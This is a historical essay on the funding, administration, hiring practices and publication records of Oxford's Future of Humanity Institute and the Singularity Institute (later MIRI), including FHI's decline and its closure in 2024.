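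How much of FHI's funding counts as gifts therefore depends on whether one traces the money to its original source or counts only what donors gave FHI directly. If the Martin School's grants all came from Martin's own money, nearly four-fifths of the £4.16 million began as gifts from individuals, though much of this money had a stated purpose by the time it reached FHI. Only about a fifth of the total came directly from donors.

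Being part of Oxford did not make FHI rich. Sandberg's total of £4.16 million was worth around $6.5 million, while MIRI took in $10.4 million from 2010 to 2016 alone. Adding the two grants Sandberg left out would bring FHI roughly level with MIRI, but over a longer period.

### What the public money was for

European taxpayers funded FHI twice, through ENHANCE and the European Research Council, but neither grant was specifically for AI risk. The Research Council grant was meant to improve on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should not act until they have good reason to think the action is safe. Deciding when an action is safe enough is also a problem with new medicines and geoengineering, so a panel could approve the project without taking a view on intelligent machines.

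Some of the "academic grants" that Open Philanthropy mentioned in 2017 also came from private sources. It named FHI's other funders as the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. Of these, only the European Research Council spends public money. The Leverhulme Trust is a private foundation that awards grants through much the same application and review process as a public agency.

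Ó hÉigeartaigh also mentioned that one grant had ended and FHI had failed to get a follow-on grant. He named neither the funder nor the subject, so we can't tell whether a panel had turned down AI risk research. He said FHI was now writing applications for work closer to its main concerns, which suggests he thought academic funders might pay for it.

### Work that paid the bills

According to Sandberg, staff in the early years sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The FHI staff member who complained of having to "chase academic funding pots" also worried that potential donors might notice that FHI's research was scattered and decide not to give. FHI would then need still more grants for side work, which would make its research look even more scattered.

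European Union funding only partly explains FHI's work on human enhancement. Bostrom had co-founded a transhumanist association in 1998, and both he and Sandberg cared about the subject before anyone paid them to study it. FHI wound the work down from about 2010 because its members had come to think enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Sandberg wrote his account long after that change of mind, so it may make the early research look more like a distraction than it felt at the time.

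The insurer Amlin asked FHI whether its industry's reliance on shared risk models could cause a general collapse like the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Insurers estimate their losses from storms and earthquakes with complicated mathematical models, and many firms use the same few. If a shared model is wrong, those firms may all run short of money after the same disaster. The researchers studied how people in the industry used the models, and in 2015 they produced a system for scoring the danger. Sandberg calls the research useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to another Oxford institute.

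One grant had ended and nothing had replaced it, so FHI depended on the insurance project to keep its key researchers and core staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought the project was good for FHI. He said he preferred money from "companies that sponsor rugby teams when they're not sponsoring FHI". In his view, Amlin would never have given the money to MIRI, so FHI was not competing with its allies. He also expected solid work on an ordinary kind of risk to lend credibility to the stranger work on human extinction.

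Amlin also paid for things that academic funders wouldn't. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that a successful grant application had to be "lean and tight", covering researchers' salaries, perhaps a workshop, and the bare minimum of administration. FHI did far more outreach, policy work and hosting of visitors than a normal philosophy group, and no grant paid for people to organise it. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been working as manager, fundraiser, press officer and conference organiser, among other jobs, while Bostrom lost research time to paperwork. Amlin's money let FHI hire a project manager and an administrator who doubled as Bostrom's assistant. Bostrom was then finishing *Superintelligence*, his book about AI, and the funding for hurricane insurance research may have given him more time to work on it.

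The other weakness of project grants is that they end. FHI had spent its reserve fund on keeping Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong employed between grants. By the end of 2013 it had 13 staff, up from four or five in 2011, and the money for several of them would run out late in 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore made rebuilding the reserve his first priority for donations, ahead of hiring anyone new. A reserve could also help FHI win grants, because FHI could offer to pay part of the cost of a larger project, and he had heard that reviewers liked to see this.

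He was writing for people deciding where to give, so he had good reason to stress how much their money would achieve. But his account is probably fair, because he also told them that FHI could usually get a grant for something "reasonably close" to what it wanted to do, and that he would be reluctant to see too much money diverted from organisations with fewer options.

The second Martin School grant shows that restricted money could still serve FHI's wider purpose. Two researchers on that programme, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, produced the widely cited and often misunderstood estimate that automation might put 47% of jobs at risk. Their estimate had little to do with human extinction, but the programme also brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's conferences on AI.

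### Open Philanthropy's millions

In early 2017 FHI had unrestricted reserves of about £327,000, enough for roughly four months. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.62 million, of which £1 million was to go into the reserve and most of the rest to new junior staff. The money was meant to let FHI make job offers without waiting to hear about a grant, and promise existing staff that it could cover gaps between projects. FHI said in its announcement that it would now depend less on large academic grants when hiring.

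A much bigger award followed in July 2018. Sandberg puts it at £13.3 million and says it was then the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The funder, Open Philanthropy, describes it on its page *Future of Humanity Institute* as a series of awards of "up to" £13,428,434 over three years, part of which depended on FHI's success in hiring people. By the page's last update, in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million, worth between £9 million and £10 million, which left around £4 million uncommitted.

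Sandberg calls this funding generous and unrestricted. It had fewer restrictions than a grant for insurance research, but it came with a plan for spending it. The largest parts were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, for biosecurity researchers, and for the team working on how governments and companies should manage AI.

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totaling $20.4 million, more than the $15.9 million it has given MIRI. The money helped FHI grow to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, plus interns and visitors, with desks squeezed into any space it could find. The grants also left FHI heavily reliant on one foundation, and the largest of them depended on FHI's freedom to hire.

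### What FHI got from Oxford

FHI could not have received most of its early money without a university. Martin gave to Oxford, and the European Research Council pays its grants to a host institution that employs the researcher. The university could also accept gifts from strangers, and Sandberg recalls a significant number of small donations from ordinary people who contacted Oxford once FHI's work became known.

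FHI's colleagues at Oxford also mattered. It began inside and alongside the Uehiro Centre, which was already used to philosophers giving practical advice. The two shared offices in Littlegate House for years. The Martin School put FHI in touch with its other institutes and was willing to pay for work with policymakers abroad. Its director, Ian Goldin, pressed researchers to explain how their findings could change anything. FHI's members seem to have liked this pressure, which fitted their own aims better than the faculty's expectations did.

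In return, FHI had to work at the university's pace and under its rules. It had to pay new staff on Oxford's pay scales, even when they could have earned several times as much elsewhere. An administrator counted 308 emails needed to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The office jokingly adopted "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work.

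During the first wave of Covid-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that Sandberg says reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand it worldwide and warn of a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers. He had to drop the expansion. Some FHI staff believe that people died as a result, but nobody can know whether any government would have acted on the forecasts.

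### The freeze

In late 2020 FHI learned that it could no longer hire. FHI's closing statement says that the Faculty of Philosophy froze both hiring and fundraising, while Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university. The order surprised people at FHI, even though staff had brainstormed a year earlier about what might destroy the institute. Many of them had suggested some form of trouble with the administration, and some had named a hiring freeze.

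Ough says the freeze was occasionally eased after negotiation, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million, through the university, for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. Either the faculty allowed exceptions to the ban on fundraising, or the funder approved money that FHI then had trouble using. Open Philanthropy also gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates this grant to November 2021. Open Philanthropy's grant page doesn't explain why it paid through the charity, but doing so would have been an obvious way to avoid the faculty's accounts.

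FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years, so the hiring freeze amounted to a slow closure. Staff left as usual and FHI couldn't replace them. By June 2022 it had no more people than in 2017. It never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. Sandberg blames this first on the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and then on the freeze. He doesn't say how much of the unspent money Oxford held and how much Open Philanthropy never paid out because the hires it was waiting for didn't happen.

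FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, left in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had started the program at FHI in 2017, and it had benefited from four years of affiliation with Oxford. Sandberg writes that it left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". The departure hurt FHI but did not obviously hurt the research, which continued outside the university.

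Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. Tanya Singh, who had run much of the institute's administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, followed in June 2022. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

### The faculty's side

The faculty has never publicly explained its decisions. Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018, and several FHI staff say relations got worse under him. He declined to comment to Ough. Most of the criticisms of FHI that might support the faculty's decisions come from people who worked at the institute.

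Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" during his time there. The offences were small, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelling without filling in risk assessments. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also describes a SIM card that FHI bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bills. Such lapses would matter little in a group of four, but by 2019 FHI had about 40 people, and the faculty was answerable for all of them.

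The faculty was by then in effect handling the administration of an organisation larger than itself, most of whose members were not philosophers. According to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, the faculty judged research by papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A department in that position takes on the paperwork and legal responsibility but gets less of the academic credit it cares about. Neither Sandberg nor Ough says how much FHI's grants contributed to the faculty's overheads. That figure would help show whether the faculty had too few administrators because of its own choices or because FHI's funders had not paid for enough of them.

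Bostrom made little effort to repair relations with the faculty. By all accounts he spent hardly any time on them, because he wanted to protect his own and his researchers' time to think. Cotton-Barratt said in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

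FHI had also tried to bypass the faculty by getting Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to ask Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request went down badly. That is understandable, because if a university lets one donor dictate how its departments run a research group, other donors will soon make similar demands.

In the final report, Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", several times misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford, and kept the informal habits of a tiny group for too long as it grew. He still describes the last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle FHI. They may be right about the motive, but their evidence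 is mostly the effect of the rules on them, and an overwhelmed department might have imposed much the same rules.

### The email of 1996

Two scandals made FHI's position worse. In autumn 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in fraud. He had planned to give huge sums to the causes FHI cared about, and some of its staff had spent that summer travelling to and from his base in the Bahamas.

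On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had written that Black people were "more stupid" than white people and that he thought this was true, and he had used a racist slur to illustrate how others would hear such a statement. Émile P. Torres, a critic of Bostrom's circle, had found the email, and Bostrom released it first, with an apology in which he repudiated it as "disgusting". In the apology, he blamed unequal access to education, food and health care for some differences in ability, but said that the possible role of genes was outside his expertise. Critics took this as support for their view that his philosophy was a form of eugenics, and some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology.

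Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. When the rest of the staff asked what would happen to the institute, the university reportedly told them nothing, on the grounds that this was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the investigators did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he went back to work. A few months later the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

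### Why did Oxford close it?

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, had learned of the closure in March from a university IT worker who asked him to return his computer.

Oxford's statement says that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", that it decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford are likely to continue the institute's important work. Bostrom says officials told him more specifically that the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and they said no. This is his account of a private conversation, but Oxford has not contradicted it.

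The dates partly support the denial. The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email cannot have started FHI's decline, but it could have hastened the end. Bostrom was suspended for most of the year when FHI most needed a negotiator, and a faculty already tired of the institute had one more reason not to make an effort.

Dislike of the subject is a weaker explanation. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, was in the same faculty and outlived FHI. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. The faculty was evidently willing to house research on the future of AI, at least by groups other than FHI.

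Lack of administrative capacity is a plausible explanation, and Sandberg himself says the faculty had too little of it to hire people for the 2018 grant, but it doesn't explain why FHI could not go elsewhere. Senior staff discussed handing the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university, but they valued the connection with Oxford and hesitated to give it up. They also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. Some suspect that the Faculty of Philosophy blocked it, though they have produced no proof, and neither faculty has said why the talks failed. If Physics was willing to take FHI and Philosophy objected, a shortage of administrators would be a weak reason for objecting. Letters between the two faculties might show what happened, but nobody has published any.

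Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. At that time, FHI had its largest staff, a funder willing to pay for more, and a governance team that would soon show it could manage without Oxford.

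## Whom could the institutes hire, and did credentials matter?

Oxford limited whom FHI could appoint long before the 2020 freeze. Appointment panels expected a conventional academic record, and many people who wanted to work on AI risk didn't have one. The Singularity Institute could hire anyone it liked, but it paid low salaries and could offer no tenure, no doctoral students and little academic standing.

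### The Singularity Institute's staff around 2011

Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, never attended college. The science writer Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his essays and thought it part of his charm. When Horgan asked whether college was overrated, Yudkowsky agreed with economists who call it mostly a positional good, meaning that a degree is valuable largely because other people lack one.

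Muehlhauser had no degree either, and Danaylov (2012) raised this criticism with him in an interview, *Luke Muehlhauser*. He had assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until a volunteer talked him into applying over Skype. Within nine months of first contacting the institute, he had gone from intern to researcher to executive director. Late in 2011, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he answered a supporter who worried about how this would look. He said nobody there had to "pay your dues", and the institute didn't require a PhD or care which college its researchers worked at.

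Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research in 2009, had been an exception. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1989. But he isn't among the staff the institute described to Karnofsky in February 2011, and by the end of that year Muehlhauser was listing "our lack of a PhD on staff" among the common complaints about the institute.

The Singularity Institute (SIAI) also hosted visiting fellows, who ranked below its salaried staff. In the summer of 2009, fifteen readers of LessWrong lived and worked together in a big house in Santa Clara. That winter Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, invited more people on a rolling basis. The institute paid for room and board, and for flights if necessary, but gave the fellows no stipend. Visits lasted from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the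 Singularity Institute*, the appeal for the summer of 2010.

The fellows were a mixed group. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks of his holiday there working on the Summit's website and academic papers. An 18-year-old who had just dropped out of high school asked what skills to learn, and Salamon replied with her email address. Another reader pointed out that a month without pay would be hard to manage, and such terms suit students and people between jobs much better than a lecturer with a family.

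Fellows and volunteers who did well could get jobs. Peter de Blanc was a visiting fellow in 2009 and a research fellow by early 2011. Carl Shulman did a good deal of volunteer work, including several papers, before the institute hired him in the summer of 2011.

*SIAI* (2011), a supporter's analysis of the institute's tax returns, noted that Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer in industry. The supporter worried about the cost of recruiting good programmers and academics and suggested moving to "a cheaper part of the planet", but the institute stayed in the Bay Area.

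### From workshops to high salaries

When the institute turned to mathematics in 2013, enthusiasm was no longer enough, so it began inviting people to research workshops to find out who could do the work. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, an April workshop made progress on three problems, and the organisers also "learned a great deal" about the participants. Eight people came for a week in July and eleven for a week in September.

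The workshops also served as long job interviews. MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed to several new results. Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for the December 2013 workshop, where he showed that he could contribute in several ways, including by writing. By June 2015 he was running MIRI, as he told readers of the EA Forum in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*.

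Pay was still low at this point. MIRI paid Soares $70,000 in both 2016 and 2017. Charities must list their best-paid ordinary employees on Form 990 only if those employees earn more than $100,000, and MIRI's returns on ProPublica list none before 2018. Then MIRI began hiring engineers. In 2019 it paid the programmer Edward Kmett $428,513, more than three times what it paid Soares, his boss. Its total spending on salaries rose from about $0.3 million in 2013 to $4.1 million in 2020.

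Researchers' pay also rose, but more slowly. In 2024 Soares earned $236,614 and Fallenstein $239,947. Abram Demski, whose blog post had described the main result of the July 2013 workshop, earned $169,915, plus $132,111 in other compensation. All three had taken part in MIRI's 2013 workshops, where it covered food and lodging, and were on its payroll eleven years later.

Asked in 2011 what the institute would do with $100 million, Muehlhauser said it would probably argue its case in person to the world's best mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and philosophers, then offer enough money to hire those it persuaded. He gave the Fields Medalist Terence Tao as an example. MIRI never had that much money, and it hired people it had already tried out and some expensive programmers.

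### FHI's appointment panels

FHI could offer an Oxford affiliation, but it had to choose people whom others at Oxford would accept. Sandberg writes that in the early years members of other faculties sat on its appointment panels, and some candidates had to show that they could produce work those outsiders would understand. Although FHI was meant to bring disciplines together, it later became "nearly impossible" to hire a senior person whose home discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy.

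FHI did make some hires outside philosophy. It appointed two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, and Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017. The barrier to such hires seems to have been highest for senior people, perhaps because a faculty has to keep a senior appointee for longer.

Sandberg also says the rules made it impossible to hire people from outside the usual academic route, meaning anyone other than postdoctoral researchers from elite universities. He says this was bad for minorities and in some cases practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He gives no names or numbers, so readers can't check how often this happened. His explanation is plausible, because a panel that accepts only people from elite universities will tend to reproduce any imbalance at those universities. But recruiting among the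 readers of one web forum, as the Singularity Institute did, is not a reliable way to correct that imbalance.

The panels had a reasonable case too. A historian or a chemist on a panel could more easily tell whether a candidate had published in good journals than whether the candidate had anything useful to say about superintelligence. The rules also made it harder for a director to fill an institute with his friends.

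FHI guarded against bad hires with short contracts. Sandberg says that firing people is "basically impossible" at Oxford, so FHI hired them for two or three years and let the contract run out if the appointment had been a mistake. This allowed it to take chances on unusual candidates. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of those it hired were offered an extension. He doesn't say how many of the others had already decided to leave, or whether his estimate includes the years of the hiring freeze, when FHI had little choice about keeping people.

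In his view, the short contracts had the useful side effect of attracting people who loved the work and putting off "careerists". They must also have put off people with children, mortgages or a permanent offer elsewhere, though some of them presumably loved the work too. Sandberg himself argues that this kind of research needs stability and long-term funding, and a group that replaces most of its staff every two or three years has little stability.

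FHI had plenty of job applicants but often found them too narrow and too little interested in connecting their work with other people's, so in 2018 it also began training people itself. The Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to explore and learn, and FHI began paying for doctoral students whom Oxford had already admitted, in subjects from law to zoology. Their admission served as the conventional credential, so FHI only had to judge whether they were interested in its questions.

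### What a credential tells an outsider

A doctorate or a post at a good university summarizes other people's judgments of a researcher. Someone who can't follow a proof about self-modifying machines can still check whether its author has a doctorate in mathematics. If so, several mathematicians have read a long piece of the author's work and approved it. That is weak evidence about any later claim, but it takes only a minute to find.

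In the discussion under Salamon's call, a commenter who was evidently Yudkowsky wrote that writing up his mathematics "with impressive Greek symbols" for publication mattered less than finishing his book on rationality. A sympathiser of the institute, evidently the decision theorist Wei Dai, replied that its plans depended on donors, most of whom were not experts in AI or decision theory. "What do they have to go on except status?" he asked. He thought the formalities of hiring and funding were a rough way for a group to be rational together. Dai himself had once published a cryptographic design only on a mailing list and his own homepage, and it had still collected about eighty citations.

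The institute judged people by watching them work rather than by their degrees. This is probably better evidence for the person doing the hiring. A week of doing mathematics together shows whether someone has ideas, notices mistakes and can explain a result, while a doctorate shows that they could do so a few years ago on another subject. But a donor who wasn't there learns only that MIRI was impressed, which doesn't help the donor decide whether MIRI is a good judge. This is why Karnofsky, who couldn't assess the work himself, asked the staff for achievements that would impress outsiders.

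Vassar, the institute's president, had a plan that would have met part of this demand. He wanted to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. According to Karnofsky's notes, the staff hoped this would demonstrate their general competence. In effect, the institute would have relied on the experts' credentials for a project unrelated to AI.

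Muehlhauser doubted that a lack of degrees was the real obstacle. Yudkowsky had once argued that people who complained about the missing PhDs would have dismissed the institute anyway. Muehlhauser thought people were more likely to dismiss it for its shortage of published research, which it could do something about.

### Keeping out cranks

Universities also use credentials to save time. Any group that works on the fate of humanity will hear from people who have worthless theories they consider complete. One commenter on Salamon's call said Yudkowsky was constantly meeting people who thought they could easily solve Friendly AI. Requiring a doctorate excludes most of these people, but it also excludes some good candidates.

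Salamon worried more about capable people who didn't apply. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had held back from contacting the institute for fear of not being good enough, and she told readers to apply and "let us be the one to say 'no'". She argued that reading one more application took little effort compared with what the institute would lose by missing a capable applicant. In an earlier appeal, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, the institute looked for rationality, general competence and unusual skills, and Salamon did the first round of screening herself.

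Much of the selection happened on LessWrong before anyone applied. Someone who had argued there for a year had left a public record of how they reasoned and responded to correction, and hiring committees rarely get evidence that good. But the forum had grown up around Yudkowsky's essays, so people who stayed were likely to agree with him. In the same discussion, one reader asked why the institute recruited from a mostly amateur pool instead of from companies such as Google and IBM. In another comment there, someone who was evidently Yudkowsky dismissed people trying to build general AI, including Goertzel, and wrote that an intelligent person who had read all of LessWrong should be able to discard such projects. Goertzel had spoken at the Singularity Summit that October as the institute's director of research.

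Goertzel may well have been wrong, but a filter based on one man's essays can't show whether that man is a crank, which is what a sceptical outsider most wanted to know.

### Colleagues, students and the missing writers

A doctorate also comes with a supervisor and fellow students, and often leads to a job that includes supervising students. The Singularity Institute built a partial substitute online. Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory, readers proposed solutions, and a workshop and an active mailing list followed.

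FHI gave this network some of its standing. In 2006 it started the group blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong later grew. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote chapters for the book on the subject that Bostrom co-edited. Although he had no academic post, he could meet academics at Oxford and publish with its university press because people with such posts invited him.

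The institute couldn't replace the training as easily. In a 2011 video, Muehlhauser estimated that it had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written". He said the thinking was done and the institute lacked only researchers who could write it up, and he repeatedly asked for such people. Doctoral students spend much of their training learning to turn a good idea into a paper that strangers can follow and check. The institute didn't care about PhDs, but it was short of this skill. MIRI mentioned writing when it explained why it had hired Soares, which suggests that the skill mattered to it.

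### Did credentials select against the right people?

The best defence of hiring without credentials is that requiring them makes it harder to recruit for a neglected subject. Someone who has spent ten years earning a place in a discipline risks their reputation by working on a question that colleagues find absurd, while an outsider risks much less. An institute that insists on credentials while its subject is still disreputable will reject many of the people who are willing to work on it and have to choose among people who mostly aren't.

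FHI's experience gives this some support. For most of its life it drew on the conventional pool, and it complained that the applicants were too narrow even after *Superintelligence* had made its subject respectable. Shulman worked with both institutes. The Singularity Institute let him prove himself as a volunteer, with papers on arms control and machine ethics that he presented at academic conferences in 2009, and then gave him a job. He later became a research associate of FHI, a title it also gave to outside collaborators such as the economist Robin Hanson. Associates probably did not have to go through the panels that controlled salaried posts. If so, FHI valued Shulman's work and could use it without having to defend his record to another faculty.

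Bostrom and Sandberg both had academic careers and still worked on subjects that colleagues derided, so credentials don't necessarily make a person unwilling to do such work. They may just make willing people rarer. Successful careers are also a biased sample, because visiting fellows who stayed are much easier to trace than those who went home after a month and did nothing more about AI.

The defence also depends on the date. In 2009, anyone willing to live in a shared house and work on AI risk for no pay had shown real commitment, whatever else they lacked. By 2021, when MIRI was paying Kmett even more than in 2019, a person could join the field for the salary, so an employer could no longer infer much from their willingness to work on AI risk.

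## How much of the work was peer reviewed and published?

Muehlhauser thought a shortage of published research did the Singularity Institute more harm than its shortage of degrees. MIRI's own list of publications shows that it had published little when he arrived and much more later. The list contains 118 papers and reports from 2001 to 2025. The table below counts each one once, under the year MIRI lists it and by the most formal venue named in its entry, so a technical report later published in a journal counts as a journal article.

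| Years | Reports, working papers and preprints | Book chapters | Workshop papers | Conference papers | Journal articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 31 |
| 2013–2017 | 40 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 72 |
| 2018–2021 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2022–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 64 | 9 | 7 | 25 | 13 | 118 |

About a third of the entries (38) appeared in a journal or at a full conference, where referees normally read a paper before it is accepted. The referees can't all have been equally strict. Half of the fourteen early conference papers came from the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy series, and eight of the 25 conference papers overall came from a small annual conference on artificial general intelligence. But MIRI's list also includes two papers from Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence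 in 2016 and one from NeurIPS in 2018. Both conferences are selective, and in computer science a paper at either can count for as much as a journal article.

The table slightly overcounts some work and undercounts other work. *Logical Induction* accounts for three entries, though it is one piece of work. MIRI still lists only the preprint of a 2017 survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the next year. The year headings also inflate the count for the middle period, because MIRI files a paper under the year of its first version. Three of the ten journal articles listed under 2013 to 2017 are dated 2019 or 2020, and one of those three is still listed as forthcoming.

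MIRI's list leaves out web essays, which made up most of Yudkowsky's early writing. His essays on rationality appear only as a book, one of five that MIRI published itself and lists separately.

Yudkowsky is not an author of any of the thirteen journal articles. Five have a co-author from FHI, usually Bostrom or Armstrong. Only three came from agent foundations, MIRI's name for its mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should decide, learn and modify itself. MIRI considered this its most important research, but it was the least likely to be published in a journal.

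### FHI's first two years

FHI published far more than the Singularity Institute, and much sooner. According to Sandberg, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, and had another 32 papers in preparation. By the end of 2007, after seven years, the Singularity Institute had produced only two working papers and a chapter, all by Yudkowsky.

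Forty journal papers in under two years would be ten each for Bostrom and his three salaried researchers, and philosophers rarely write that fast. Sandberg took the figures from a report FHI wrote about itself, and they may include papers members had begun elsewhere or work by unpaid associates. But even if half of the papers shouldn't be counted, FHI published more journal articles in its first 21 months than MIRI lists for 25 years.

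Few of the forty can have been about AI, since FHI was still mostly studying human enhancement. Sandberg says a fair amount of the output may have been done to satisfy grants, and that members felt "strongly constrained" to write papers other academics would recognise as academic. The count is good evidence that a small Oxford group could get its work through peer review when it had to, but it is little help in estimating how much reviewed research on AI risk existed.

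FHI didn't send everything to journals either. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software) was a technical report, and FHI's best-known work on AI was a book.

### Why the Singularity Institute stayed out of journals

A researcher on a short Oxford contract needs papers to win the next post or grant, but nobody at the Singularity Institute needed a journal article to stay employed. Yudkowsky's salary came from donors, many of whom had come across his ideas online, so he could have refused a journal's request for a month of revisions without risking his salary.

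Journals are also much slower than LessWrong, where an essay could have hundreds of readers the same day. In April 2011 Muehlhauser posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, and a commenter who had looked up waiting times put the average at well over a year, approaching two. MIRI later waited even longer with Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The paper went online in 2016 and appeared in the Journal of Symbolic Logic in 2019.

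No journal covered the whole subject, and a paper on Friendly AI might have needed a referee who understood mathematical logic, moral philosophy and computer science. This was a weaker excuse, because suitable journals existed for parts of the work. Muehlhauser named several that took papers on machine ethics, including *Minds and Machines* and *AI & Society*. *AI & Society* eventually published a paper on AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

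The institute also feared that good ideas about machine intelligence would help careless people build it. It kept some early work private, and Muehlhauser conceded in 2012 that telling outsiders about research they could never see did little to show that the institute could do research. This fear became important in 2018, but it can't explain much of the early gap, since Yudkowsky was posting a great deal of his thinking online.

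### Muehlhauser argues both sides

Muehlhauser had argued for publishing in journals in early 2011, in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He was writing a paper on Friendly AI and had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics. He thought the field had not yet caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from 2001. He partly blamed the institute because, unlike almost every other research institute of its age, it had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. MIRI's list supports this, as its first journal articles date from 2012.

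He expected publishing in journals to help with fundraising as well as ideas. He wrote that many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and that the institute's views would look less "cult-like" in a journal. Good philosophers who had no time for unreviewed work might start to read Yudkowsky, and some would criticise him, sometimes correctly.

Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to show how much rewriting this would take. In that paper, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. To explain "volition", he described someone who picks box A because they think it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In his sense of the word, the person's volition is to have box B.

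A philosopher would say that this person wants box A as a means and the diamond as an end, and would cite the large literature on what people would want if they were fully informed. Muehlhauser also found that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for correcting a mistake about means, as with the boxes, and for changing a person's ends, as might happen if people "had grown up farther together". Someone could accept that an AI should correct their mistakes about boxes but strongly object to its acting on ends they don't yet have. A referee would probably have made Yudkowsky separate the two meanings, which would have improved the paper.

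By April, Muehlhauser had heard some "pretty good reasons" against publishing in journals. Articles on websites, including Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more readers and more effect than those in journals. A journal paper took a lot of time, money and expertise, and journals disliked novelty. It was easier to influence academics who had already overcome these obstacles, as Shulman was doing.

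Some of his readers were not convinced. One argued that peer review usually improves a paper and stops authors from misdescribing their opponents or picking only the literature that suits them. Another also favoured journals, but had just read a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers, one of the best philosophy departments in the world, that named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a working paper from 2001. The dissertation shows that an unrefereed document could reach an academic philosopher, though one dissertation in ten years is not many.

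Several of them argued about Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online without sending it to a journal. He is a poor model for the institute because other mathematicians had wanted the answer for a century and were willing to spend years checking his proof, whereas nobody outside the institute's circle was waiting for a theory of Friendly AI.

One reader suggested that the Singularity Institute should leave journal publishing to FHI. The institutes never adopted this as a policy, but the five journal articles with FHI co-authors loosely fit that arrangement.

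By mid-2012 Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute and defending papers as a way to reach busy people who used peer review to decide what to read, and to make his staff write more clearly. But he said that almost all the work on Friendly AI took place outside papers.

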